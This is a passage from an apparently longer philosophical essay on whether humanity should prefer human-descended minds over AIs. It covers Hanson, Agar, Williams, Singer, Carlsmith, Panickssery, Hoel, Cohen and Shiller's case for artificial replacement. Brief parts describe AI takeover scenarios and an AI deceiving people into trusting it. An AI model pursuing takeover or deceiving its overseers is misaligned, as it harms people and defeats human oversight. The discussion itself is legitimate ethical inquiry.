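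For anyone who wants to stay at home, this rule is much stricter than the proposal's. Moravec also raises a difficulty for any rule based on origin. He expects former humans and former companies in space to trade designs until it is hard to tell which were once human and which were once companies. If enhanced people and AIs share enough parts, most minds will eventually have both human and AI ancestors.

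### Agar's objection that enhancement could cost us what we value

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people have a strong reason to remain human. He supports moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or near what is "currently possible" for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that (quoted in Blackford, *Destiny and Desire*, 2021). His markers of what is currently possible are Albert Einstein's intellect, the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt and the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived.

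Agar thinks the value of many experiences is relative to a species. Friendship, art and even morality matter to us partly because of the sort of creature we are, and a far more capable creature might have no use for them. In her review of the book, Bronstein (2010) reports that Bostrom expects posthumans still to enjoy chess and quantum physics. Agar questions the basis for this expectation, and Bronstein agrees with him. She points out that few people take much pleasure in eating ants off a stick, as chimpanzees do, even though the two species are closely related.

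Agar also worries that posthumans might treat ordinary humans as humans treat chimpanzees, and that people with centuries to live might want to test medicines on people with ordinary lifespans. Some of the most dramatic ways of raising intelligence, such as uploading, could kill the person who tries them. Since nobody knows how any of this would turn out, he wants supporters of radical enhancement to show that the bad outcomes are avoidable before anyone goes ahead.

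Agar's objection is a problem for the proposal because it targets self-improvement, the half that people tend to find harmless. If humanity refuses to build separate minds in order to keep the things humans value, but then improves itself until nobody cares about those things, it still loses them, though more slowly. Agar could accept the researchers Benson-Tilsen hopes for, who would be about as clever as the cleverest people so far, but not unlimited growth in intelligence.

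Blackford replies that people can only choose by the values they have now, but those values already include some openness to change. A student may go to university expecting it to change what she cares about, and be glad of that. People also judge some parts of human nature to be bad, from which the philosopher Allen Buchanan infers that their standard of goodness doesn't simply come from their idea of what is human. He sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts if the good ones are safe. Blackford adds that evolution may have produced a species whose nature is to try to change itself. He admits that this doesn't entirely settle the matter for a change as dramatic as radical enhancement, and he sees some reason to proceed in small steps.

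Small steps create a problem for Agar, because what is "currently possible" changes as people do. If each generation gained 15 IQ points, every gain might count as moderate to the people making it, yet after ten generations people would be 150 points above those alive today. To object, Agar has to measure from today's humans. He can defend this by saying that we are those humans and that the reasons in question are ours. But the fifth generation could say the same about itself, and it would have no cause to regret having left us behind. Agar therefore gives people alive now a good reason to move slowly and notice what they are losing, but less reason to think that later generations will be badly off.

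His definition of a species is a weaker part of the case. He counts creatures as one species if they are normally able and willing to reproduce together, a test that means little once laboratories make most embryos. Bronstein suggests defining a species instead as a group that takes part in "a common act of social reproduction", which presumably includes raising and teaching the young. By that definition, an emulation who helped bring up her grandchildren would belong with us, while a biological genius who cut off contact with other people might not. This is an attractive way to think about descent, but an AI that taught children every day would also have some claim to belong.

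### Hanson's argument that AIs are literally descendants

Hanson, who did AI research from 1984 to 1993, takes the phrase "mind children" from Moravec and from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Moravec used it as the title of a book in 1988. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which appeared in August 2023, Hanson means it quite literally. His argument has roughly these steps:

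1. A person's "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever parts of them shape their own behaviour and that of their descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
3. People want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving them tendencies to value things such as laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty.
4. AIs that help to build new AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on.
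5. AIs will therefore carry our "genes" forward, which makes them our descendants.
6. Evolution gave people a fear of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them. It also favours instincts for helping one's descendants, however odd they are. To turn the fear of rivals against AIs is an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares creating AI to settling space. Someone might want to keep everyone on Earth because space is much bigger and its inhabitants would one day dominate. He thinks loyalty to one's own side is no reason to do this, because nobody lives in space yet and anyone's descendants might go there. Similarly, he says, humans occupy a small region in a huge space of possible minds, and AIs are the descendants who will spread into the rest of it.

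In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson adds a test for whether it makes sense to favour a group. Favouring one's family or region tends to spread one's own genes or ideas, so he calls such groups fertile. Favouring one's own generation over later ones doesn't spread anything, and he considers favouring biological humans over artificial minds infertile in the same way. He suspects that people who fear AI are partly recoiling from the idea of a metal mind. Larry Page also accused Elon Musk of this kind of prejudice.

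Hanson allows one exception in his space analogy, though only in brackets: some hostility might be reasonable for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. Most people expect their descendants to be biological, and biological descendants will be badly suited to a world where the best jobs go to software. The exception therefore covers nearly everyone who plans to have grandchildren.

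It is also unclear why anyone should care what natural selection favours. It would favour a man who donated sperm to every clinic that would take him, and men who don't do this aren't making a mistake. In the conversations, Hanson makes the weaker claim that people often don't know what they want, and that a theory which predicts that they want something may give them some reason to go along with it. At best, that reason could decide between options that otherwise seem equally good.

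Human-level AIs didn't exist when Hanson wrote, but that does little to help his argument. People can reasonably ask what AIs would do with power before they have it, just as a government can ask what a militia would do with guns before arming it. Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of Bob, who likes murder. People can fear Bob gaining power without being bigots, because some differences are dangerous. A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by saying that AIs might never unite against humans, just as clever people don't band together to defeat everyone else. That would make AIs less of a collective threat, but it wouldn't make any of them our relatives.

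### Descendants in which line?

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects to the first step of Hanson's argument. His definition of "genes" covers both DNA and memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, but these are separate lines of inheritance with their own generations. A human body contains many such lines, and the post argues that Hanson's definition would count even the bacteria that leave a person's gut as descendants.

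If genetic and cultural inheritance are separate lines, someone who calls AIs our descendants has to say which line they mean. AIs inherit from human culture but not from human DNA, which might have no place in a world that AIs took over. The post therefore explains people's hostility to AI as siding with their DNA in a competition between the two lines, not as an evolutionary mistake.

This is a good answer to the word "literally", but it leaves open which line of descent people should care about. Many parents care more about what they teach their children than about their DNA. Adoptive parents pass on no genes, and hardly anyone denies that an adopted daughter is really their child. Hanson could say that an AI is like an adopted child.

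The comparison fails in one important respect, because an adopted daughter has the same kind of brain, body and emotions as her new parents, even though she shares no recent ancestors with them. Their teaching works partly because she is already disposed to love, play, feel ashamed and want friends. An AI gets the lessons without those dispositions. This may not matter if culture alone can pass on what Hanson says AIs will inherit. But if that inheritance depends heavily on human biology, the AIs may not receive it, which weakens his third and fourth steps.

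### Values would drift without AI too

Hanson has a second argument, which doesn't need the word "descendant". In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he says that the future was never going to share our values, with or without AI. He makes three assumptions:

- Humans are culturally very flexible, as anthropologists have shown.
- Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed a great deal, at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change.
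- Technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so.

Hanson concludes that our human descendants will soon have very different values, perhaps soon enough to conflict with people who are still alive. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so ten doublings take about 150 years. If it grew fifty times faster, ten doublings would take about three years. On Hanson's assumptions, a person could live through as much cultural change in three years as has occurred since the 1870s.

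This matters for the proposal because enhancement would probably speed up the drift, and emulations could speed it up the most. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a human generation of 25 years in about nine days. People who give up AI to protect human values and then fill the world with fast emulations might see those values change just as quickly.

How much human values have already drifted depends on what counts as a value. In Lantz's account, Hanson argues about this with Katja Grace, an AI researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI. Hanson lists things ancient people would hate about the present, such as our neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and putting romance before family duty. Grace suspects that people's means have changed a lot but their ends much less, and that something like enjoying life has always been one of those ends.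 Mowshowitz adds that much ancient worship was transactional, so someone who prayed to Apollo for practical reasons might stop if he learned it didn't work, without feeling that he had betrayed anything.

Hanson replies that it isn't clear how general a value has to be before its loss matters. A person may be content for a particular song to disappear as long as people still like hip hop, for hip hop to disappear as long as there is still music, and for music to disappear as long as people still enjoy something complex and skilful. He knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. Almost all very specific values drift, but very general ones hardly drift at all, and even some peculiar AIs might keep them.

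The two arguments are also in tension. The claim that AIs will inherit love and liberty is reassuring only if those values last. But Hanson expects inherited values to change beyond recognition, and in a later essay, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he predicts that the cultures of digital minds would evolve quickly away from human ones and dominate the world. By then, knowing that such minds descended from us would tell us very little about whether we would like what they do.

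### Whether human biology holds values in place

Hanson says that anyone who fears drift in AIs more than in humans must believe that AIs would drift toward values we find worthless, while our human descendants would stay within bounds, whatever technology they used or culture they grew up in.

Mowshowitz would be mostly fine with a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC spreading across the galaxy, and he would say the same about most past human societies. He thinks this is because of particular features of biological humans. A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* gives the example of a Stone Age hunter-gatherer, who would find most of the modern world incomprehensible but would still recognise families, love and beauty in it. The same person would find nothing to care about in a future full of spotless, empty houses.

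A plausible explanation for this is that human babies have much the same needs in every culture. They want food, touch and company, they form attachments, and they grow up to feel jealousy, pride and grief. A culture that ignored all this would have trouble getting its children to carry it on, which has limited the values that any culture so far could hold. Training an AI involves no such limit. The AI may behave like a person because people reward it for doing so, and nobody can assume that the behaviour will continue when the rewards change.

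Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also talked with Hanson, is less sure that AIs are so different. He imagines bringing Plato to the present and suggests that after ten years Plato might find our world ordinary. Hanson says many people would attribute this to Plato's being human, and would not expect it of a mind from a larger space of possible minds. But AIs would start from our culture, at our point in history, rather than from just anywhere in that space. Aaronson agrees that training on everything people have written gives AIs some understanding of human values, though an AI could understand those values without holding them.

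Biology probably keeps human values closer together than AI training would, at least at first, which is an argument for the proposal. But the proposal would also remove much of that biology. Gene editing changes the needs that babies are born with. Emulation removes the body, and editing an emulation can remove what remains of the biology. By the later stages of continued self-improvement, hardly any of the biology that held values in place might be left, unless people had deliberately kept it.

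### Drift as a reason for more care

Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for the claim that AIs will have human-like values. Companies will train AIs to do useful work in a human economy, but it doesn't follow that the AIs will care about what humans care about. Hanson also relies on law and social pressure to stop AIs from killing or robbing people, as they mostly stop humans from doing so. Carlsmith doubts that these would still be strong enough if AIs held most of the hard power.

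His reply to the argument from drift is more interesting, because he grants Hanson the facts. Suppose that even without AI, future humans would come to value something as worthless to us as turning the world into paperclips. People who care about the future should then want to do more to influence it. They would have reason to worry about human descendants too, but no new reason to stop worrying about AIs.

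Hanson says this kind of control is unfair to our descendants. He argues that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values, so we should leave later generations alone. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad, if they could reflect on it fully. Perhaps somebody could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards, and he had good reason to leave later generations free to correct him.

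Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks argument has had little to do with how values change. If he is right, the Greeks might still be horrified by us after thinking it all through. We might be equally horrified by what comes next, and it is hard to see why we should be calm about that.

None of this means people should impose today's opinions on future generations. Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress of a kind we would endorse on reflection, and he admits that trying to shape the values of future people still makes him uneasy. Hanson argues that holding values in place across a competitive world would require some form of global government, which he considers enormously dangerous. He also fears that a civilisation determined not to change would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay.

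This reflects a large difference in what the two sides want. In Econlib (2016), Hanson rated three futures from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best). He gave 2 to a future in which humans go on without any AI until they die out naturally, 5 to one that reaches the emulation stage, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans become extinct a year after that stage. The survival of biological humans is therefore worth about a tenth of a point to him, and presumably rather more to most people. He stresses that these are his personal values and that his expertise is in facts.

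Even so, Hanson doesn't accept everything that descends from us. He told Mowshowitz that a vastly uniform future would be pretty disappointing, and that he hopes for something complex and interesting. In *On Disowning Descendants*, he compares people who reject the future to parents considering disowning a child. He says they should first study how the child lives, what it enjoys and how it would criticise them. If they still want to disown it, he can't confidently say they are wrong. Carlsmith could agree with nearly all of this advice, but the need to study such minds first is a reason to create them slowly, if at all.

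### What evidence would decide between them

Part of the disagreement is about values. Someone who values human descent for itself, whether through genes or an unbroken series of lives, has made no factual error that Hanson could correct. But most of the argument is about whether AIs will keep human values and how well humans would keep them otherwise, and people could learn more about both.

Researchers could use history to learn how much values drift. If some concerns appear in every recorded society, and survived the moves from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, Grace and Mowshowitz are probably right that the core of human values is stable. Researchers could also ask people who grew up as foragers or subsistence farmers and later moved to cities. If most of them came to endorse the values they found there, and not just the medicine and the food, the drift so far has been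 the kind Aristotle might have accepted. If many still think, after decades, that something essential is missing, Hanson's view is more plausible. Researchers could also test whether values change faster in countries with faster-growing economies, since his forecast depends on it.

For AIs, the most useful experiment would test Hanson's fourth step. Researchers could train an AI to care about a list of human values, have it train a successor with no human correction, and repeat this for many generations. They would need to test each generation in unfamiliar situations where imitating people brings no reward. If the AIs still valued friendship and liberty after fifty generations, Hanson's claim about inheritance would be much more convincing. Human descent would look like a better safeguard if those values had weakened or changed into different ones.

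That experiment would not show whether human biology was what the AIs lacked. To learn that, researchers would have to compare AIs with emulations that had absorbed the same culture and had the same freedom to change. If only the emulations kept their values, there would be good reason to draw the line where the proposal does. Small versions of the AI experiment are possible now, but the comparison won't be possible until somebody can emulate a person.

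## Page against Musk: whether preferring humans is speciesism

Some people would still want the top thinkers to descend from humans even if AIs kept human values very well. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, told Elon Musk that he considered this preference a prejudice.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Page and Musk quarrelled at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people, two of whom were at the party. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to his 2013 birthday, according to Fox Business'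 *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* and Fortune (2023). Musk testified in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that it happened in 2015. He said that OpenAI exists because of the insult, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The accounts seem to come from Musk and other guests rather than from Page, so Page's exact words and reasons are uncertain.

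Page's prediction and his accusation of prejudice are separate claims, and the accusation could be fair even if the prediction is wrong. A mind that wins a competition for resources has shown that it is good at getting them, which is no reason to be glad that it won. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), doubts that people will merge with AI by default, because they have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after a computer defeated Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but the humans now add nothing.

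### The charge, and how far it reaches

The philosopher Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which is about how people treat animals. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suffering is bad because of what it is like for the one who suffers.
2. A person's race makes no difference to how bad a given amount of suffering is, so racists are wrong to count some people's suffering for less.
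3. Species makes no difference to this either.
4. Similar interests therefore deserve equal weight, whoever has them.

Giving interests equal weight doesn't require treating all beings the same. A pig has no interest in voting, so nobody wrongs it by denying it a vote. A digital mind that felt nothing would presumably have no interests, so ignoring it would not be speciesist. But if a digital mind could suffer and make plans, Singer's principle would cover it, and the material it ran on would not justify discounting its interests.

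The proposal favours a line of descent rather than a species, so it would include descendants so altered that no biologist would class them as *Homo sapiens*. This does little to answer Singer's objection, because ancestry is as irrelevant as species to how bad suffering is. Racists and aristocrats also favour people by ancestry, and that does not justify their preferences.

The charge of speciesism is much weaker when it concerns which minds to create. A mind that nobody builds has no interests to discount, just as a couple who stop at two children don't discriminate against a third. Someone could therefore fully accept Singer's principle, promise to treat every conscious AI as well as they would treat a human, and still oppose building AIs that surpass humanity. Anyone who thinks better minds ought to exist will object, but their objection is an argument for creating successors rather than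 an accusation of prejudice.

This separation has limits. A government that discouraged births in one ethnic group would insult and harm the group's living members. If conscious AIs already existed, a ban on creating more might harm them in a similar way. The case is harder if a conscious AI wants to become smarter and humans forbid it while enhancing themselves. That ban would restrict an existing being because of its origin. To answer Singer, the people enforcing it would need a further reason, such as danger to everyone else.

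### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Singer in the essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) sets out and defends Williams's argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

Williams denies that anything is important from the point of view of the universe, so there is no cosmic scale on which humans rank high or low. But humans can still matter more to us, and he finds it unsurprising that they do. He thinks "it's a human being" can be a reason with no further reason behind it. People who hear that a fire has trapped human beings in a building send help without first asking what the victims are like.

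Williams thinks that racists and sexists, unlike people who prefer humans, usually offer a further reason when challenged, such as a false claim about intelligence, which turns out to be a rationalisation. Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher who supports human enhancement, replies that this difference is accidental, because a racist could drop the false claims and say he simply prefers his own race. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually behave, not what is possible. But a racist who admitted his preference would be no better than the others, so something else has to separate good loyalties from bad ones.

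Williams also mentions that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, whereas other animals never will. This difference may not separate humans from AI. A chatbot can already produce an argument for its own rights, though nobody knows whether it is conscious. If a conscious AI asked why its interests counted for less, it could understand the answer "because you aren't human" and object to it.

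Williams calls his opponents personists because they think what matters is being a person, which means having qualities such as reason and self-awareness, whatever one's species. Williams asks why those qualities matter. If they matter because we care about them, we also care about being human. If they are simply better, the personist has brought back the cosmic scale of value. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a philosopher's teaching notes, makes the good reply that humans can also judge from a human point of view that they count for no more than other beings, so Singer doesn't have to appeal to the universe's point of view either.

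Williams also attacks the impartial observer, an imaginary figure who feels everyone's suffering equally and whom some philosophers use as a model for moral judgement. He thinks such a being would find this unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu both object that their observer would also feel everyone's happiness. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation to anyone who felt all that pain. He may be right, but a judge can weigh two people's injuries fairly without feeling either one, so Singer doesn't need the observer.

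Neither Williams nor Singer has shown that the other's starting point is a mistake, and Grau suspects that their dispute comes down to two different sensibilities. For his own side, he claims only that being human can count morally. He doesn't say how much it counts, and he allows that a non-human might sometimes have equal or higher status.

### Conquerors who mean well

Williams tests the personists with a story about aliens who are wiser and fairer than humans. After studying the Earth, the aliens conclude that the world would be better if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or perhaps removed us. Williams suspects that personists would have to collaborate, because by their own standards their wish to resist could be just another prejudice. He would resist out of loyalty to his species, much as a people might defend its culture against assimilation.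 He asks everyone else, "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) applies the same question to aliens who come to attack.

Singer answers that he is on the side "that does what is right". He finds it fanciful that a fair and far-sighted judge could ever see no alternative to removing humanity. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks people should reject the instinct to side with their species.

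Savulescu would let people resist because self-interest and the wish to live one's own life are also reasons, even when they conflict with morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking for a moral reason. Savulescu is also drawn to the view that moral status rises with mental capacity, and admits that this would give smarter people a stronger right to live. He says people might have reason to create vastly superior beings "rather than continue the human line". This view of moral status should also worry supporters of the proposal, because endless enhancement would leave unenhanced people with lower moral status than enhanced people, even if nobody ever built an AI.

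Savulescu's main objection to Williams is that species is arbitrary. Being human is a matter of chromosomes, or of who can breed with whom, and neither seems important in itself. He imagines learning that half the human population is based on silicon instead of carbon, and expects that nobody would much mind. Grau agrees, but thinks this leaves Williams's view intact. Williams means the everyday idea of a fellow human, which is older than any theory of genetics, and the silicon neighbours would still fit it. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also sides with Williams against Savulescu.

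Grau's answer defends Williams well but creates a difficulty for the proposal. If we would accept the silicon neighbours without asking who their ancestors were, then someone becomes one of us through a shared life rather than descent. A separate mind that had lived among people for long enough might also qualify.

### Conquerors who don't

Alexander describes an easier case to judge, in which scientists detect a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He also thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

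His reason is that the aliens would violate the basic rights to life, liberty and property. Singer could agree, since he can condemn a massacre without giving human lives any extra weight. The example shows that resisting a violent takeover needn't be speciesist, but it gives no reason to prefer human descent. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force. Williams's aliens are the better test for the proposal because they are gentle and have good reasons.

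### A plain preference for one's own

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't claim that human descent has any special moral value, and in *Why I am not a successionist* she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires the future to include biological humans.

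In reply to a reader, she compares preferring humans to preferring one's own family. It would be odd for her to tell someone else to prefer her family to their own, but she expects everyone to want the right to prefer theirs. She also expects most people to want humanity to continue. Her preference is therefore a poor argument against someone who doesn't share it, but a good reason for those who do to act together.

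Another reader objected that he had an inborn urge to hurt people who opposed him and worked hard to suppress it. An inborn preference needs examining before anyone acts on it. Panickssery's preference probably withstands examination better than the reader's urge, because most people who think carefully about loving their families want to go on loving them, and hardly anyone wants to keep an urge to hurt others.

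She doesn't want humans to stay the same. She accepts very gradual improvement if each generation comes from the last and endorses it, which is how she thinks of the evolution of humans from chimps. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks she might agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own very remote descendant, if she could seriously reflect on each step.

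Her llama story combines two things that could be wrong. The llamas aren't the chimps' descendants, and they stop the chimps from having more children. If the llamas left the chimps alone to raise their families and only became the better thinkers, much of the horror would disappear, which suggests that the sterilisation caused most of it. Llamas would still run the chimps' world, which might trouble someone who values descent for itself.

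### Futures that nobody can judge

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks keeping humanity human should be a basic aim for the long-term future. He argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that people can make moral judgements only about futures they can recognise. He doubts that one person's murder would mean anything to a planet-sized mind, or that murder would mean much to a digital being that could copy itself without limit. He thinks our ethics will no longer apply to a civilisation that becomes different enough from ours.

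His test for a recognisable future is whether Shakespeare's plays still reflect anything in the civilisation and whether its members can still appreciate them. He would call it a horror if parents, lovers and enemies had changed so much that no one could learn anything about them from Shakespeare.

Hoel rejects three kinds of future on these grounds, and two of them consist of changed humans:

- In the first, parents design their children's genes. He fears that they will choose intelligence over empathy and produce gifted people who despise everyone else.
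- In the second, AIs take over. He thinks a system can be very intelligent without being conscious, so a world of AIs might contain no experience at all.
- In the third, people link their brains until they merge into a single mind, which he compares to the murder of billions.

He supports the first fear with a rule from evolutionary biology. A gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related they are, *b* is the benefit to the relatives and *c* is the cost to the helper. Some biologists add a benefit to the whole group, *Be*, which makes the condition *rb* + *Be* > *c*. If *r* is 0.5 and *b* and *c* are both 1, the first condition fails because 0.5 is less than 1. Adding a group benefit of 0.8 raises the total to 1.3, so the gene can spread. Hoel thinks parents who design a child will ignore the benefit to the group, because their own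 child would bear the cost and everyone else would share the gain. This worry is reasonable for a free market in genes, though parents also have to live with their children and may want kind ones for that reason.

Hoel's claim about judgement is harder to accept. If our ethics didn't apply to inhuman futures, he couldn't call them horrors. He could reply that we are judging the loss of human life as we know it, which we do understand. But we can also judge some of what might replace it. It would be bad for a planet-sized mind to be in agony, even if nobody could follow its thoughts.

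Hoel's Shakespeare test doesn't depend on descent either. A conscious AI that had grown up with the plays and was moved by *King Lear* might pass, while a distant human descendant who found them dull would fail. Hoel is therefore at most a partial ally of the proposal. He too is suspicious of AI, but he would stop human enhancement long before anyone became unrecognisable.

### Partiality like that for family

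A supporter of the proposal has at least four ways to argue that preferring human descent is unlike racism, and Panickssery's comparison with family is the most natural. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) examine it closely in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. Many people would let you save your drowning brother instead of two drowning strangers, but hardly anyone would let you save one stranger instead of two because he was of your race. Pugh and colleagues infer that an attachment justifies partiality only if the relationship itself is valuable.

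They then ask whether humanity is such a relationship, using two versions of a burning building:

- A permanently unconscious human is in one room, and a kind alien with all the capacities of a person is in the other. They think you should save the alien.
- A conscious human is in one room and the same alien is in the other. Here they think you may save the human.

In the second case, the human's mind is no better than the alien's, so any reason to prefer the human has to come from a relationship. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the relationship could be the shared history in which humans, and only humans, developed their distinctive abilities. But this reason is weak, and it applies only after people have met their duties to all persons. They still worry that even this partiality may amount to speciesism.

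The weakness of the preference for humans matters less when people are deciding which minds to create, because an AI that is never built isn't harmed. Even a slight preference could settle the matter if nothing else were at stake, but usually something else is, such as the health of existing people whom a superintelligent AI might cure.

This defence doesn't show that humanity should never create top thinkers not descended from humans. People may favour their families, but they may also leave their money to a stranger if their children don't need it. In the same way, humanity could decide to share the future with separate minds. Family feeling does support a right to refuse, so that nobody creates such minds without our consent.

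It also gets weaker over time. After ten generations, a descendant inherits on average less than a thousandth of any one ancestor's DNA, and few people feel much for relatives that distant. Each generation can love the next, and this could continue until descendants had changed beyond recognition, but people alive today would have little personal reason to favour those descendants. Meanwhile, separate minds that lived alongside humans for centuries would share a history with them.

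### Keeping something valued that already exists

Some people would keep humanity even if they could replace it with something better, as they might keep an old building. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude, which Pugh and colleagues illustrate with the Great Pyramid. Suppose builders could put up a finer pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and building on its site. Cohen could say that they should leave the old one standing, because its value is a reason to keep that particular pyramid. People can also value an object because of its connection with them, such as a shabby table where their family has eaten for years. Cohen thought both attitudes applied to humanity, the second because humans "are us".

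This comes closer to "never", because the reason still holds when a better replacement becomes available. But it is a reason only against demolition, so Cohen's objection wouldn't apply if the builders could put the new pyramid on empty land. His view therefore counts against replacing humanity but not against creating separate minds that leave it intact. A supporter of the proposal could doubt that humanity would stay intact for long alongside much smarter minds. Cohen also accepted that a large enough gain could justify a loss, as long as people regretted what they had lost.

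Cohen's view doesn't favor descendants enhanced beyond recognition, and it may even count against creating them. He wouldn't want a genetic change to eliminate all our bad traits, such as envy, because he thinks they are part of the creatures we cherish. Williams makes the related point that hopes for self-improvement can come dangerously close to self-hatred. Pugh and colleagues reply that people can want to improve human nature without hating it or replacing it. That is true of modest changes, such as slowing memory loss in old age. But masons who turned a pyramid into a railway station one stone at a time would not have preserved the pyramid. Someone who relies on Cohen to keep out AIs has a similar reason to limit human enhancement.

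### The right of present people to shape their future

Williams's aliens might be right about what would be best and still not be entitled to decide it for us. Many people would say this without thinking that humans are better than anyone else. It would be just as wrong for humans to redesign a peaceful civilisation of octopuses for its own good. This defence answers the charge of speciesism best, because anyone who has a life to lead has the same right to decide for themselves.

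It supports "not without our consent" almost by definition, since a right to decide includes the right to say yes. But it can't support "never", because if people in 2026 have a right to shape their future, so do people in 2126, and a ban nobody could lift would take that right away from them.

In practice, it is hard to decide how many people must consent. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person in eight billion block the decision, while requiring only a bare majority would let 51% of people hand over the future of the other 49%. Neither Page nor Musk was entitled to settle the matter at a party or through a company. A conscious AI would also have a claim to be consulted once it existed, so people who want humans alone to make this decision have a reason to make it before anyone builds one.

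This defence holds however much our descendants change. But like Cortese's argument from self-determination, it gives no reason to favour them over AIs, because any conscious AI would also have a right to shape its own life.

### Descent as a sign of shared values

The last defence is the safeguard view, which treats ancestry as evidence of good values. An insurer charges young drivers more because they crash more often, not because their lives matter less. Similarly, distrusting minds not descended from humans isn't speciesism if the evidence is good. But racists also judge character by ancestry, so the evidence has to be better than theirs, and anyone who can examine an individual directly should do that instead.

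Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of evidence in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies). They care about the welfare of all minds, including ones that run on transistors and have values quite unlike ours. They think an AI built with present methods probably won't care about other minds at all. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills every human, destroys young alien civilisations, and then fills the galaxies with puppet shows with no audience. The shows are very complex, so the AI's goals aren't simple, but almost anyone would find the result worthless. If this prediction is right, people can oppose building such an AI for the sake of aliens and future digital minds as well as humans. The prediction is contested, though, and it concerns how people would build the AI rather than its ancestry.

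Evidence of this kind supports waiting to create separate minds until we can check what they care about. Consent wouldn't be enough, since people might agree to trust an AI that was deceiving them. The evidence would support never creating such minds only if nobody could ever find out what they cared about. Yudkowsky and Soares can even imagine a distant future in which people safely create some minds that don't value variety or sentience.

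People can infer little about a heavily edited emulation from its ancestry. The same would be true of descendants changed beyond recognition, so people would have to examine them as carefully as they would an AI.

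## The "worthy successor": the case for handing over to better minds

If humanity has a right to refuse to create separate minds that surpass it, it also has a right to create them. Successionists, whose goal is nearly the opposite of the proposal's, think it should create them, and some would accept human extinction as a result.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once people can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for them. He relies on five premises:

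1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings. Evolution favoured survival over happiness, so people age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly.
3. Resources are finite. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would produce more well-being if they went to these creatures.
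4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Replacement can be cheap for people now alive.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation would have fewer human children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but not that anyone has a duty to take part. He compares his view to Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child who can expect the best life. If that child would be artificial, Shiller thinks it doesn't matter morally that it is made of silicon.

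A voluntary extinction would be hard to complete. Suppose 99% of people stopped having children and the other 1% had enough for each generation to be 50% larger than the last. Their descendants would restore the original population in about twelve generations. Shiller could accept some of this regrowth, since he allows small human communities for the sake of diversity, but keeping them small might require the force he rules out.

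### Which premises need a theory of population ethics

The first two premises are predictions about technology and the mind. The fourth involves population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people or different numbers of people.

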